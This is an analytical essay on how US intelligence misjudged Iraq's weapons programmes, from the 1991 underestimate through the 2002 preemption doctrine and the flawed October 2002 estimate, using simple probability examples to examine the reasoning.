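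After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear weapons work. The IAEA set up an Action Team in April 1991 to run the inspections. The team had only six people at first, two of them clerical staff. Inspectors found that Iraq had tried at least five ways of enriching uranium. The most advanced was electromagnetic isotope separation. Magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply, so they can be collected separately. The United States had used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology.

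Iraq had built one such plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where it aimed to make 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. It was building a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres to the north-west. The inspectors also found European centrifuge technology and plans for a bomb. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), estimated that the whole effort had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth $5–10 billion. They thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

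Later evidence made the plants look less advanced. Albright found that Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and that problems with the separators made full production unlikely for many years. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded. On that view, the American forecast was late by only a few years. The agencies' much larger error was missing an industrial programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

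Iraq also had a faster plan, which inspectors learned about only in 1995. In August 1990 its leaders ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and make a bomb within six months. The stock included French fuel and almost 14 kilograms of Soviet-supplied uranium enriched to 50 percent, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. France had supplied its fuel for Osirak, and the Israeli raid had not destroyed it. When coalition bombing stopped the work in January 1991, Iraq was several months behind schedule and unlikely to finish before the summer.

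Iraq had been hard to watch. The Iraqis chose electromagnetic separation partly because the main equipment was not on export control lists and they could make prototypes themselves, so there were fewer suspicious purchases to notice. They built Ash Sharqat without foreign contractors. Iraq also pretended that Israel's strike on Osirak had ended Iraqi nuclear ambitions, and the French technicians who would have been working at the reactor were no longer there to contradict it.

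The agencies also read too much into how little evidence they had found. How far a lack of evidence should lower suspicion depends on how likely analysts would be to detect a real programme. Suppose they start with a 50 percent probability that a programme exists. If they would detect nine in ten real programmes and they see nothing, the probability falls to 9 percent. If they would detect only one in ten, it falls only to 47 percent. In November 1990 the agencies' ability to detect Iraq's programme was closer to the second case than they realised.

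The coalition's air forces had the same problem, because they could attack only sites they knew about or suspected. The Robb-Silberman Commission says the air forces bombed nearly all the key nuclear facilities, while the Arms Control Association says they missed significant parts of the programme and left inspectors to destroy the rest.

### Concealment and the end of inspections

In the first months of inspections, according to FAS, Iraq buried most of its electromagnetic equipment, then dug it up and moved it between sites by convoy to hide it from inspectors. When inspectors located it, Iraqi officials repeatedly refused them access. Iraq admitted to its large enrichment programmes that summer, after the IAEA confronted it with evidence, but still did not declare all of its centrifuge work.

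In August 1995 Kamel, who had ordered much of the concealment, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges. The material was new evidence of deception, but most of it concerned work done before 1991. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had stopped its nuclear programme in 1991 and then spent years hiding its past work.

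According to the Acronym Institute, the IAEA concluded that it had accounted for all the nuclear material significant to Iraq's weapons programme and had eliminated the country's physical ability to make more in useful amounts. But Iraq never gave the inspectors a full set of the centrifuge documents it had obtained from German engineers, and it kept many of its weapons teams together. It also failed to account for its chemical and biological stocks, which the Security Council later legally required it to do.

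US analysts interpreted these gaps with 1991 in mind. In 1994 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brings together the US agencies' nuclear specialists, agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its weapons programme in secret but had not yet begun. The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had just hidden a programme of this size. But the Robb-Silberman Commission found that it gradually became a presumption, and that some analysts treated evidence against it as a sign of successful concealment. Time magazine's summary of the CIA's own retrospective was similar. It said the agency assumed Saddam was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about them before.

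After 1991, analysts could easily make the opposite of the November 1990 mistake. They had learned that a lack of evidence meant little when nobody was inspecting Iraq, but it meant much more in 1997, when inspectors could search for hidden sites and were monitoring the declared ones. Albright calls this monitoring the most stringent nuclear inspection programme ever instituted. It might have missed a single centrifuge or some laboratory research, but it was meant to detect an attempt to make a bomb before Iraq could finish one.

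The inspectors left in December 1998, after Saddam had stopped them from doing their work. The following year the joint committee reported that it still had no specific evidence of a revived programme, but that Iraq now had more opportunity for secret research. In December 2000 the agencies judged that Iraq still did not appear to have taken major steps to revive the programme. In October 2002 Albright revised his account and wrote that the inspectors' absence raised deep concern that Iraq was making "steady progress toward nuclear weapons". He also considered whether Iraq had bought enough material abroad for a bomb, but said no evidence of this had emerged.

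The absence of inspectors was a good reason to be less certain, but not evidence that Iraq had made progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought intelligence agencies had a broadly accurate picture of the nuclear programme until 2002, but overestimated Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. It suggested that they may have done so partly because they assumed production would keep growing whether or not inspectors were there.

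### A clock with no starting date

Through the mid-1990s the US agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a bomb. They counted this breakout time from when Iraq set up a dedicated centrifuge programme, and assumed it would have some foreign help. Albright reports that in its version the CIA also assumed both sanctions and inspections had ended. If Iraq obtained fissile material abroad, the time could fall to less than a year.

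In October 1997 the joint committee repeated the estimate but admitted that, six years after the Gulf War, the agencies could not be certain whether the estimate's starting point was "in the past or future". The committee had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme.

The estimate could therefore support almost any deadline, depending on when Iraq was supposed to have started:

| End of year | Time left if Iraq restarted in 1991 | Time left if it restarted at the end of 1998 | Time left if it had not restarted |
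|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3 to 5 years | Not applicable | 5 to 7 years |
| 1997 | 1 year at most | Not applicable | 5 to 7 years |
| 2000 | None | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 7 years |
| 2002 | None | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 7 years |

A cautious leader will tend to assume the earliest possible start, so the estimated time left shrinks by a year every year, even if analysts learn nothing new. By 1997 the shortest version of the estimate had run out, and Iraq could in theory have had the material for a bomb. But the agencies had not changed their estimate of how long the work would take, and if Iraq had not restarted, it was as far from a bomb as before.

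It can be reasonable to think a secret programme more likely as time passes, but how much more likely depends on the chance of detecting one. Suppose that in any year when Iraq has no programme, it has a 10 percent chance of restarting one, and that inspectors catch half of all running programmes each year. As long as they find nothing, the probability of a hidden programme levels off at about 11 percent, because each year without a discovery offsets the added chance of a restart. If the inspectors then leave and nobody else could detect a programme, the probability rises to 28 percent after two years and 42 percent after four.

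Those increases come entirely from the assumed 10 percent, which is a guess about Saddam's intentions. Even with a 42 percent chance that Iraq had started a programme, a bomb would probably not be close, because any programme would most likely have started after the inspectors left. The chance that one had already been running for five years would be only about 6 percent.

Iraq could plausibly have started a centrifuge programme when the inspectors left in December 1998. On the agencies' estimate of five to seven years, it would then have produced enough material for a bomb between the end of 2003 and the end of 2005. But only half of the CIA's conditions for even that timetable had been met, because UN sanctions were still in force. According to the October 2002 estimate, a weapon was unlikely before 2007 to 2009, which is five to seven years from 2002.

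## The 2002 US National Security Strategy and the case for acting before proof

A forecast of five to seven years would normally give a government time to learn more. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration argued that waiting was too dangerous for the United States, and between June and September it developed that argument into a general doctrine. It called the doctrine preemption, although much of it concerned prevention.

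President Bush introduced the argument for acting early to army cadets on 1 June, in his *Graduation Speech at West Point* (2002). He said that deterrence "means nothing" against terrorist networks with no country to defend, and that containment fails when dictators can secretly give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. He argued that if the United States waited for threats to "fully materialize", it would have waited too long.

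Vice President Dick Cheney applied the argument to Iraq on 26 August in a speech to military veterans, published as the White House's *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002). He said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. He also said that Saddam would get nuclear weapons fairly soon, though "just how soon, we cannot really gauge". Cheney recalled that analysts had told him before the Gulf War that Iraq was at least five years from a bomb, and that they learned afterwards it might have been within a year of one.

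That was a good reason to distrust forecasts, but Cheney's evidence that Iraq had resumed its nuclear work was weaker. He cited defectors, including Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. But Kamel had defected in 1995, so he could not have known what Iraq did after the inspectors left in 1998.

On 8 September the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, made the best-known statement of the argument in CNN's *Interview With Condoleezza Rice* (2002). Asked how close Iraq was to a nuclear capability, she said there would always be some uncertainty about how quickly Saddam could get nuclear weapons, but that nobody wanted the "smoking gun" to be a "mushroom cloud". The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, objected to the phrase "smoking gun" the same day, in an interview reproduced by Leading to War (2002). He said the phrase belonged to law enforcement, and that the way to be absolutely certain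 that a dictator has a nuclear weapon is for him to use it.

The White House published the National Security Strategy later that month. Its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, contains the central claim that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction" and the stronger the case for anticipatory action, even if the time and place of the enemy's attack remain uncertain. Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, describes this as a broad assertion of a right to use force against latent threats, and as the basis for the decision to invade Iraq.

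### The argument, premise by premise

The chapter's reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. An attack with weapons of mass destruction could do catastrophic harm.
2. The threat of retaliation may not deter the enemy.
3. The United States may get no warning.
4. It may therefore have to act before it knows when or where the attack will come.

The first two premises concern how bad a false negative is, meaning a decision to leave a real threat alone. This error is worse the more harm an attack would do and the less the enemy fears retaliation.

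The second premise is much stronger for terrorists than for governments. A suicide bomber with no country has little to lose, but Saddam could lose his state, his army and his life. The White House claimed only that deterrence was "less likely to work" against leaders like him. The case for attacking Iraq therefore depended on a further claim, that Saddam would either attack despite the likely retaliation or give weapons to people who would. On CNN, Rice said there was evidence of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the administration did not know of any Iraqi role in the attacks of 11 September 2001. She thought requiring such a role set the bar "far too high".

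The White House's third premise was that terrorists and rogue states would use weapons they could hide and deliver without warning. Lawyers had often accepted a first strike only against an imminent attack, usually one made visible by mobilising forces. According to USINFO's *Wolfowitz Analyzes Risks Associated With Action Against Iraq* (2002), the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, said in October 2002 that waiting for an imminent threat "assumes that we will know when it is imminent".

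This argument is serious when the weapon is known to exist. If a hostile group has a bomb and a 10 percent chance of using it in any year, always without warning, the chance that it uses the bomb within five years is about 41 percent. Waiting is therefore dangerous even if a government cannot predict the year of the attack.

Cheney also argued that once Saddam had a nuclear weapon, it would be harder to assemble a coalition, and the people who had advised waiting would then say it was too late to act. That is a good reason to act before a state has the bomb, but by the agencies' estimate, that deadline was probably still years away for Iraq.

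The argument leaves out how likely the threat is to be real and the harm done by attacking a country that turns out to be innocent. These omissions are easy to miss because "threat" is ambiguous. If it means the harm multiplied by its probability, the central sentence is nearly a truism. The sentence is wrong if "threat" means only how bad the attack would be, because an enormous harm with a negligible probability may not justify a war. The White House promised to weigh the consequences of its actions and said it would not use force in every case, but it did not indicate how much evidence it would require.

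### When the attack will come, and whether the weapon exists

Taken literally, uncertainty about the "time and place" of an attack presupposes an enemy that has or will have the weapon and intends to use it. Doubt about whether the weapon or the programme exists at all is a different problem, because an attack might then hit an innocent target. The threshold formula can leave out the harm of that mistake only if the programme is certain to exist. Otherwise, that harm counts and may determine whether an attack is justified.

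The chapter deals with the first kind of uncertainty. It lists traits that rogue states share, including that they "are determined to acquire weapons of mass destruction". The White House had therefore assumed hostile intent before it began to argue for acting early. Its aim of stopping such states before they could threaten anyone with the weapons plainly covered unfinished programmes as well as finished bombs, but the open question was still how soon a programme would succeed. For cases where there might be no programme, the chapter offers little beyond a promise of better intelligence.

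The third premise is also weaker when the existence of a weapons program is in doubt. Inspectors can look for a centrifuge plant, even though spies may never learn the date of a surprise attack. Waiting then gives inspectors time to find out more, and anyone who argues against waiting has to show that inspections would not help.

Cheney argued that the return of inspectors would give "no assurance whatsoever" that Iraq was complying and might bring "false comfort". He recalled that in 1995 inspectors had been about to declare Iraq's chemical weapons and longer-range missile programmes fully accounted for when Kamel defected, and that within days they found boxes of hidden documents on a chicken farm. The inspectors had missed a great deal, but documents are much easier to hide than a working enrichment plant.

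In a single interview, Rice turned doubt about how quickly Iraq could get a nuclear weapon into a reason for not having to prove that it had a weapons programme. Her mushroom cloud remark was about the speed. Douglas Feith, then a senior Pentagon official, later defended it in National Review's *Of Rice, Mushrooms, and Lies* as a point about uncertainty, and he was right about that remark. But when the interviewer pressed her for a date, she answered that it was "not incumbent on the United States to prove" that Saddam was seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that he had to convince the world that he was not.

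Rice had also said that nobody wanted to wait for "100 percent surety" that Saddam had a weapon that could reach the United States. Rejecting certainty is sensible, but she did not say what level of confidence would be enough, and a government could still insist on 90 percent, or 60. In October, Bush repeated the mushroom cloud image without her reference to speed. He said that, facing clear evidence of peril, the United States "cannot wait for the final proof" (quoted in Stern and Wiener, *Precaution Against Terrorism*, 2006).

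Cheney's claim that there was "no doubt" supported the same conclusion in a different way. If Iraq certainly had the weapons, only the timing was unknown, and the strategy's argument applied as written. The administration therefore extended the doctrine to a case where the weapons' existence was in question, partly by declaring that question settled and partly by denying that it had to settle it. These positions are in tension, since a government with no doubt has less need to argue about who bears the burden of proof.

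The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" made the extension easier. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so it was plausible that it still had some. The warning of a mushroom cloud, however, concerned a nuclear programme that Cheney himself described as unfinished. By using one name for both, officials could combine the higher probability of chemical weapons with the much greater harm of a nuclear weapon.

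### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind attributed a far more extreme rule to Cheney in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour segment of the same name. By his account, CIA officials told Cheney in November 2001 that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar a few weeks before the September attacks. Cheney answered that if there was a one percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response", and added, "It's not about our analysis". The quotations come from Suskind's reporting of a closed meeting, and the National Security Strategy contains no such rule.

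ABC News' *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* points out that even a probability below one percent sometimes justifies some kind of action. Questioning a Pakistani scientist, for example, does very little harm compared with a nuclear explosion in a city. But an invasion that would remove the danger completely makes sense at one percent only when the harm averted is at least 99 times the harm of attacking an innocent country. When it is only four times as great, as in the first example of the threshold formula, attacking at one percent carries an expected loss of 19.8, compared with 0.8 for doing nothing.

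Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) objects that nearly anything has a one percent chance of happening, so the rule lets officials ignore analysis they dislike. It also notes that the administration did not treat every such threat as a certainty. Stern and Wiener name Iran, Pakistan and North Korea as other countries that a more precautionary government might have attacked. Because the rule allows an attack on almost any hostile state, it cannot explain why the United States chose Iraq, and the administration must have had other reasons.

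The rule also contradicts itself if leaders apply it to their own actions. Suppose there was a one percent chance that Saddam, facing an invasion and with nothing left to lose, would hand chemical weapons to terrorists. Treating that as a certainty would forbid the invasion that the rule was supposed to require. Cass Sunstein objected that the doctrine takes too little account of the harm and expense of the response. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books in 2008, wrote that in Iraq these included tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, sectarian violence and an expensive occupation with no end in sight.

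Waldron doubted that many officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have the weapons would have put the chance as low as one percent. He thought one in five or one in three was more likely. At those odds, an attack could be worthwhile if it were effective enough and caused little enough harm and expense, so the hard question was how much the invasion would achieve and how much harm and expense it would cause.

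Stern and Wiener compare the strategy to the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. They observe that the politics were reversed, since Bush had cited incomplete science as a reason to oppose the Kyoto climate treaty. They warn that measures that reduce the chance of missing a catastrophic attack generally increase the chance of a needless war.

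Some versions of the principle guard against this. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment refers to "cost-effective measures", and the French economist Olivier Godard, whom Stern and Wiener cite, argued that the more careful versions also require a response to be proportionate and provisional. On that view the Iraq war did not qualify, because a government cannot undo an invasion the way a regulator can lift a ban on a chemical that turns out to be harmless.

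### The defence, and what remained in 2006

Rice answered some of these criticisms in advance in her *Wriston Lecture at the Manhattan Institute* (1 October 2002). She said that the strategy did not abandon deterrence or containment, and that few cases would justify preemption. In those cases, the threat had to be grave, the government had to look to other means first, and "the risks of waiting" had to outweigh those of acting. This is a much better rule than the one percent doctrine, because it considers the harm that either choice could do.

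Her examples, though, fit only the easier kind of uncertainty, in which the threat is known to exist. She borrowed one from the former secretary of state George Shultz, who said that nobody waits for a rattlesnake in the yard to strike. She also cited the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American aircraft had photographed the Soviet missile sites. In Iraq, the dispute was over whether the threat existed.

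The law professor John Yoo, who had worked in Bush's Justice Department, supplied more of the missing terms. Stern and Wiener report that he proposed weighing the probability and consequences of an attack with such weapons against the effectiveness and costs of preventing it. This test could justify a strike on evidence well short of proof, but it could also rule one out. Defenders can add that a reasonable decision may still turn out wrong. Stern and Wiener accept that the risk, as it looked before the war, may have been worrying enough to justify precaution despite a high chance of error. Whether it was depends on probabilities and costs that the doctrine does not supply.

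In 2004 a UN panel on security threats, whose members included Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, challenged the premise about time. It argued that if a threat is not imminent, there is by definition time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to reconsider force later. The administration would reply that nobody can tell when a hidden threat has become imminent. That reply is strong when it applies to a terrorist cell with a finished weapon, but weaker when it applies to a state that still has to build an enrichment plant, as long as someone can look for the plant.

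The White House published a new *National Security Strategy* in March 2006, after the search of Iraq had found no stockpiles. It put more weight on diplomacy and, as The Foreign Service Journal (2006) noted, reaffirmed nuclear deterrence. But it kept the option of using force before an attack, even if it was uncertain when and where the attack would come, and stated that the place of preemption "remains the same". Stephen Hadley, who had succeeded Rice as national security adviser, said the doctrine "remains sound", according to WUSF's *Report Details National Security Strategy* (2006).

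In the new strategy, the White House conceded that the pre-war estimates of Iraq's stockpiles had been wrong, and drew three lessons. The first was that American intelligence had to improve. The second was that there would "always be some uncertainty about the status of hidden programs", with the underestimate of 1991 given as the example. The third was that dictators who bluff do so at their own peril, because Saddam's refusal to clear up the ambiguity had "forced" the United States to act. The White House now openly acknowledged doubt about whether a programme exists, which its 2002 argument had passed over, but none of its three lessons was that a government should demand stronger evidence before going to war.

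## The October 2002 estimate: how ambiguous evidence became a finding

At the end of 2000, the US intelligence agencies had seen no major steps towards a new Iraqi nuclear programme. Less than two years later, most of them judged in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) that Iraq was rebuilding one. They finished this National Intelligence Estimate on 1 October 2002, while Congress was debating military action. The Robb-Silberman Commission later compared the estimate with what investigators found after the invasion. Its *Case Study* concluded that the agencies had been right about almost nothing except Iraq's longer-range missiles.

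### What the agencies judged

The agencies opened with a list of key judgements and stated how confident they were in some of them.

| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes | High |
| The agencies are not detecting parts of these programmes | High |
| Iraq has banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | High |
| Iraq could make a nuclear weapon in months to a year once it has enough fissile material | High |
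| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate |
| When Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction | Low |
| Whether he would secretly attack US territory | Low |
| Whether, in desperation, he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda | Low |

The analysts had least confidence in the judgements that mattered most to the administration's argument for acting early. They thought Saddam was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for now, because exposure would strengthen the American case for war, but would probably attempt them if he believed his regime was about to fall. An invasion could therefore provoke the attack Bush wanted to prevent. In the threshold formula, this risk is part of C, the harm from attacking a state that does have the weapons.

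The agencies judged that Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within several months to a year if it obtained enough fissile material abroad. If it had to enrich its own uranium, they thought it probably could not make one until 2007 to 2009, because it had little experience with centrifuge plants and would struggle to get the equipment. They considered 2005 to 2007 possible but much less likely, since Iraq would need to obtain suitable centrifuge tubes in 2002 and have everything else already in place.

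The agencies' high confidence in the short timeline was that Iraq could finish a bomb quickly once it had the material. In the key judgements, they did not say how likely Iraq was to get any. For the long timeline, they counted the usual five to seven years from 2002, although most agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its programme around December 1998, when the inspectors left. The officer in charge of the estimate later explained that Iraq had begun putting the programme back together in 1999, but that the countdown had not started until the time of the estimate. So even the agencies that believed the programme had restarted thought that nearly four years of work had not brought a bomb much closer.

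In the unclassified paper of 4 October, which Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes, the agencies first gave the public a vaguer timeline, writing that Iraq "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade" if left unchecked. Three days later, in a speech in Cincinnati, Bush said Iraq could have one in less than a year if it managed to produce, buy or steal a small amount of highly enriched uranium. The agencies had applied that shorter timeline to material from abroad. By adding "produce", Bush left out the time Iraq would need to make the material itself, which the agencies expected to delay a weapon until at least 2007.

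### An estimate in three weeks

An estimate of this kind normally takes several months. Senator Richard Durbin asked for this one on 9 September, and the agencies received a draft on 23 September. Analysts met two days later to settle the text in a single session. To save time, the drafters took passages from earlier papers, and they did not send the draft to outside experts. The vice-chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, said afterwards that such experts would only have been "an amen chorus". Some of the hurry was avoidable. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked in July for an estimate that would have covered Iraq's weapons, but the CIA's congressional office never passed the request to the officers responsible.

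*The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* records what several analysts told the committee about the effects of the haste. One from the Energy Department said that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". A State Department analyst thought the key judgements did not properly reflect the text behind them, which mattered because many readers read only the key judgements. CIA analysts would have preferred to put "we judge that" before the flat statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. According to the Robb-Silberman Commission, such phrases disappeared when officials tried to make the estimate match an unclassified paper they were preparing at the same time. The joint committee of nuclear specialists did not meet in the weeks just before the analysts' session to discuss the aluminium tubes, the most disputed evidence in the estimate, despite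 several attempts to arrange a meeting.

Many of the same analysts said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions. The Senate committee agreed that haste had not caused any of the fundamental flaws. The history of each piece of evidence mostly supports this, since the important mistakes began long before September 2002.

### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. They were 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Tubes of this alloy can serve as rotors in centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. In April the CIA concluded that the tubes were probably for centrifuges.

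The Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, disagreed. It accepted that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes but thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. A centrifuge built with them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of the prototype Iraq built before the Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The department knew of no country that had pursued a bomb with so many. The CIA reasonably answered that Iraq might build what it could without foreign help, even if the design was poor. Iraq's older designs had used thick aluminium rotors.

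The department also had a better explanation for the order, which was that the tubes were for artillery rockets. Iraq made an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, and had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy for the rocket. The Nasser 81's tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as the tubes Iraq was now trying to buy.

The CIA discounted the possibility that the tubes were for rockets partly because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely". The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. They also did not know how precisely its tubes had to be machined, or the requirements for the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. In early September 2002 a CIA officer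 suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The strength of the evidence depended on how likely Iraq's rocket makers were to order the tubes. Suppose analysts start with a 30 percent probability that Iraq has revived its centrifuge programme, and that such a programme would have a 10 percent chance of ordering these tubes. If the rocket makers had an 80 percent chance of ordering them anyway, the order raises the probability of a revived programme to only about 31 percent. If they had a 2 percent chance, it rises to 72 percent. The CIA's conclusion would have been sensible if the Army's experts had been right. But all agencies agreed only that Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed that agreement to policymakers as though it were stronger evidence than it was.

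The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that rockets best explained Iraq's order for aluminium tubes. It found no sign of a centrifuge design that used 81-millimetre aluminium rotors. Rockets did not fully explain why Iraq had demanded more precise tubes than it had used before, yet was accepting cruder home-made ones just before the war. The group attributed this largely to engineers tightening the specifications to satisfy a demanding boss. The Energy Department had already pointed out that inexperienced engineers often do so when copying a design.

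### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The agencies wrote with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas in earlier estimates they had said only that it could have them. The main reason for the change was an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had begun making biological weapons in mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him.

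The foreign intelligence service would not let American officers question him, and the Pentagon's service did not try to check who he was, because it thought that was the analysts' job. CIA analysts found his account detailed and technically plausible. That was some reason to take him seriously, but a chemical engineer could have invented plausible details, and his interviewers already knew of Iraq's interest in such weapons.

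There were warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noticed that satellite pictures of the site he had described showed a wall across the path the vehicles supposedly took. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball said that the source had suffered a breakdown and might be making things up. CIA officers argued over his reliability in December, and the analysts who trusted him prevailed.

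In the estimate, the agencies cited several sources for the claim about mobile laboratories, but the three sources other than Curveball had supplied only one report each. The Pentagon's intelligence service warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another of the three took back his story in October 2003.

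After the war, CIA analysts learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 workers at a production site. American officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports in May. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of mobile germ laboratories and judged that two trailers captured in 2003 had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

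### Tanker trucks and chemical weapons

The agencies had thought that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tonnes of chemical agents. They now wrote that it probably had at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, much of it added in the previous year, though they conceded that they had "little specific information".

The claim that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons was based mainly on satellite images. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. Some were a distinctive type of tanker that Iraq had used with chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the Gulf War, so analysts inferred that the tankers were accompanying chemical weapons. They then inferred from the number of shipments that the weapons had already reached the army, and concluded from this that Iraq must have resumed production within the past year.

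If each of those three inferences had an 80 percent chance of being right, given the one before, all three would hold only about half the time. The Robb-Silberman Commission called this fault "layering". The Senate committee described the same fault, saying that analysts may build on earlier judgements but must carry forward the uncertainty in them, which these analysts had not done. Analysts also lost sight of doubts when they used a conclusion about one weapons programme to judge another. One chemical weapons analyst said that colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

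The increase in truck movements may not have been real. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again in March 2002, just when analysts began to notice the activity. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed. The United States had not regularly photographed one of the most important depots before March 2002, so analysts had nothing to compare the new pictures with.

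Informants did little to make up for the weakness of the pictures. One said Iraq had a castor oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, but they took him to mean that the factory could make both rather than doubting him.

After the war, imagery specialists re-examined the depot with help from its former commanders and concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and saw no credible sign that it had made any since.

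### Uranium from Niger

The later notorious Niger story played a small part in the estimate. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell Iraq up to 500 tonnes of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. The agencies wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium, said they could not confirm that it had succeeded, and left the matter out of their key judgements. Iraq already had about 500 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium under annual IAEA inspection. A secret supply would have helped it avoid the inspectors, but Iraq would still have had to enrich the uranium.

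In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no sale. He added that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. Most analysts thought the conversation made the original reports more credible, while State Department analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell.

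On 9 October, after the estimate was finished, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that supposedly recorded the agreement. The State Department's analysts warned that month that they might be forgeries. The CIA's weapons analysts took months to obtain copies, and the agency went on repeating the claim without mentioning the warning. When the IAEA received the documents, it saw at once that they were fake. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its three reports in April 2003, after the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, but it did find a record of a 2001 offer of uranium, which the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi had apparently turned down because of the sanctions.

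### From hypothesis to presumption

The Robb-Silberman Commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors, and only a handful of Iraqis knew about some of his decisions to give up his programmes. But it found that the suspicion had grown so strong that analysts wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could have cleared Iraq of rebuilding its programme only with specific information from a very well-placed and reliable informant. They had no such informant, so almost nothing they were likely to learn could have changed their minds.

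US policy required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed. A government can adopt that rule when it decides what to do about inconclusive evidence, but its analysts have to estimate how likely it is that the programme exists. If they also presume guilt, the presumption counts twice, once in the probability they report and again in the decision.

Analysts also treated evidence against the programme as evidence for it. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the Army's experts called this "a poorly disguised cover story". In a memorandum for a senior official, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". This inference is wrong because a failed search never makes it more likely that the laboratories exist, even if it lowers the probability only a little when they would be hard to find.

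Repetition made the evidence look stronger still. Officials who received a daily briefing saw article after article about Iraqi weapons, and often could not tell that the information came from one person. CIA reports did not usually show whether several of them came from a single source. Foreign services made this worse by exchanging information without naming their informants, so several governments could seem to confirm one another while relying on the same man. A hundred consistent reports from Curveball would all be worthless if he was lying.

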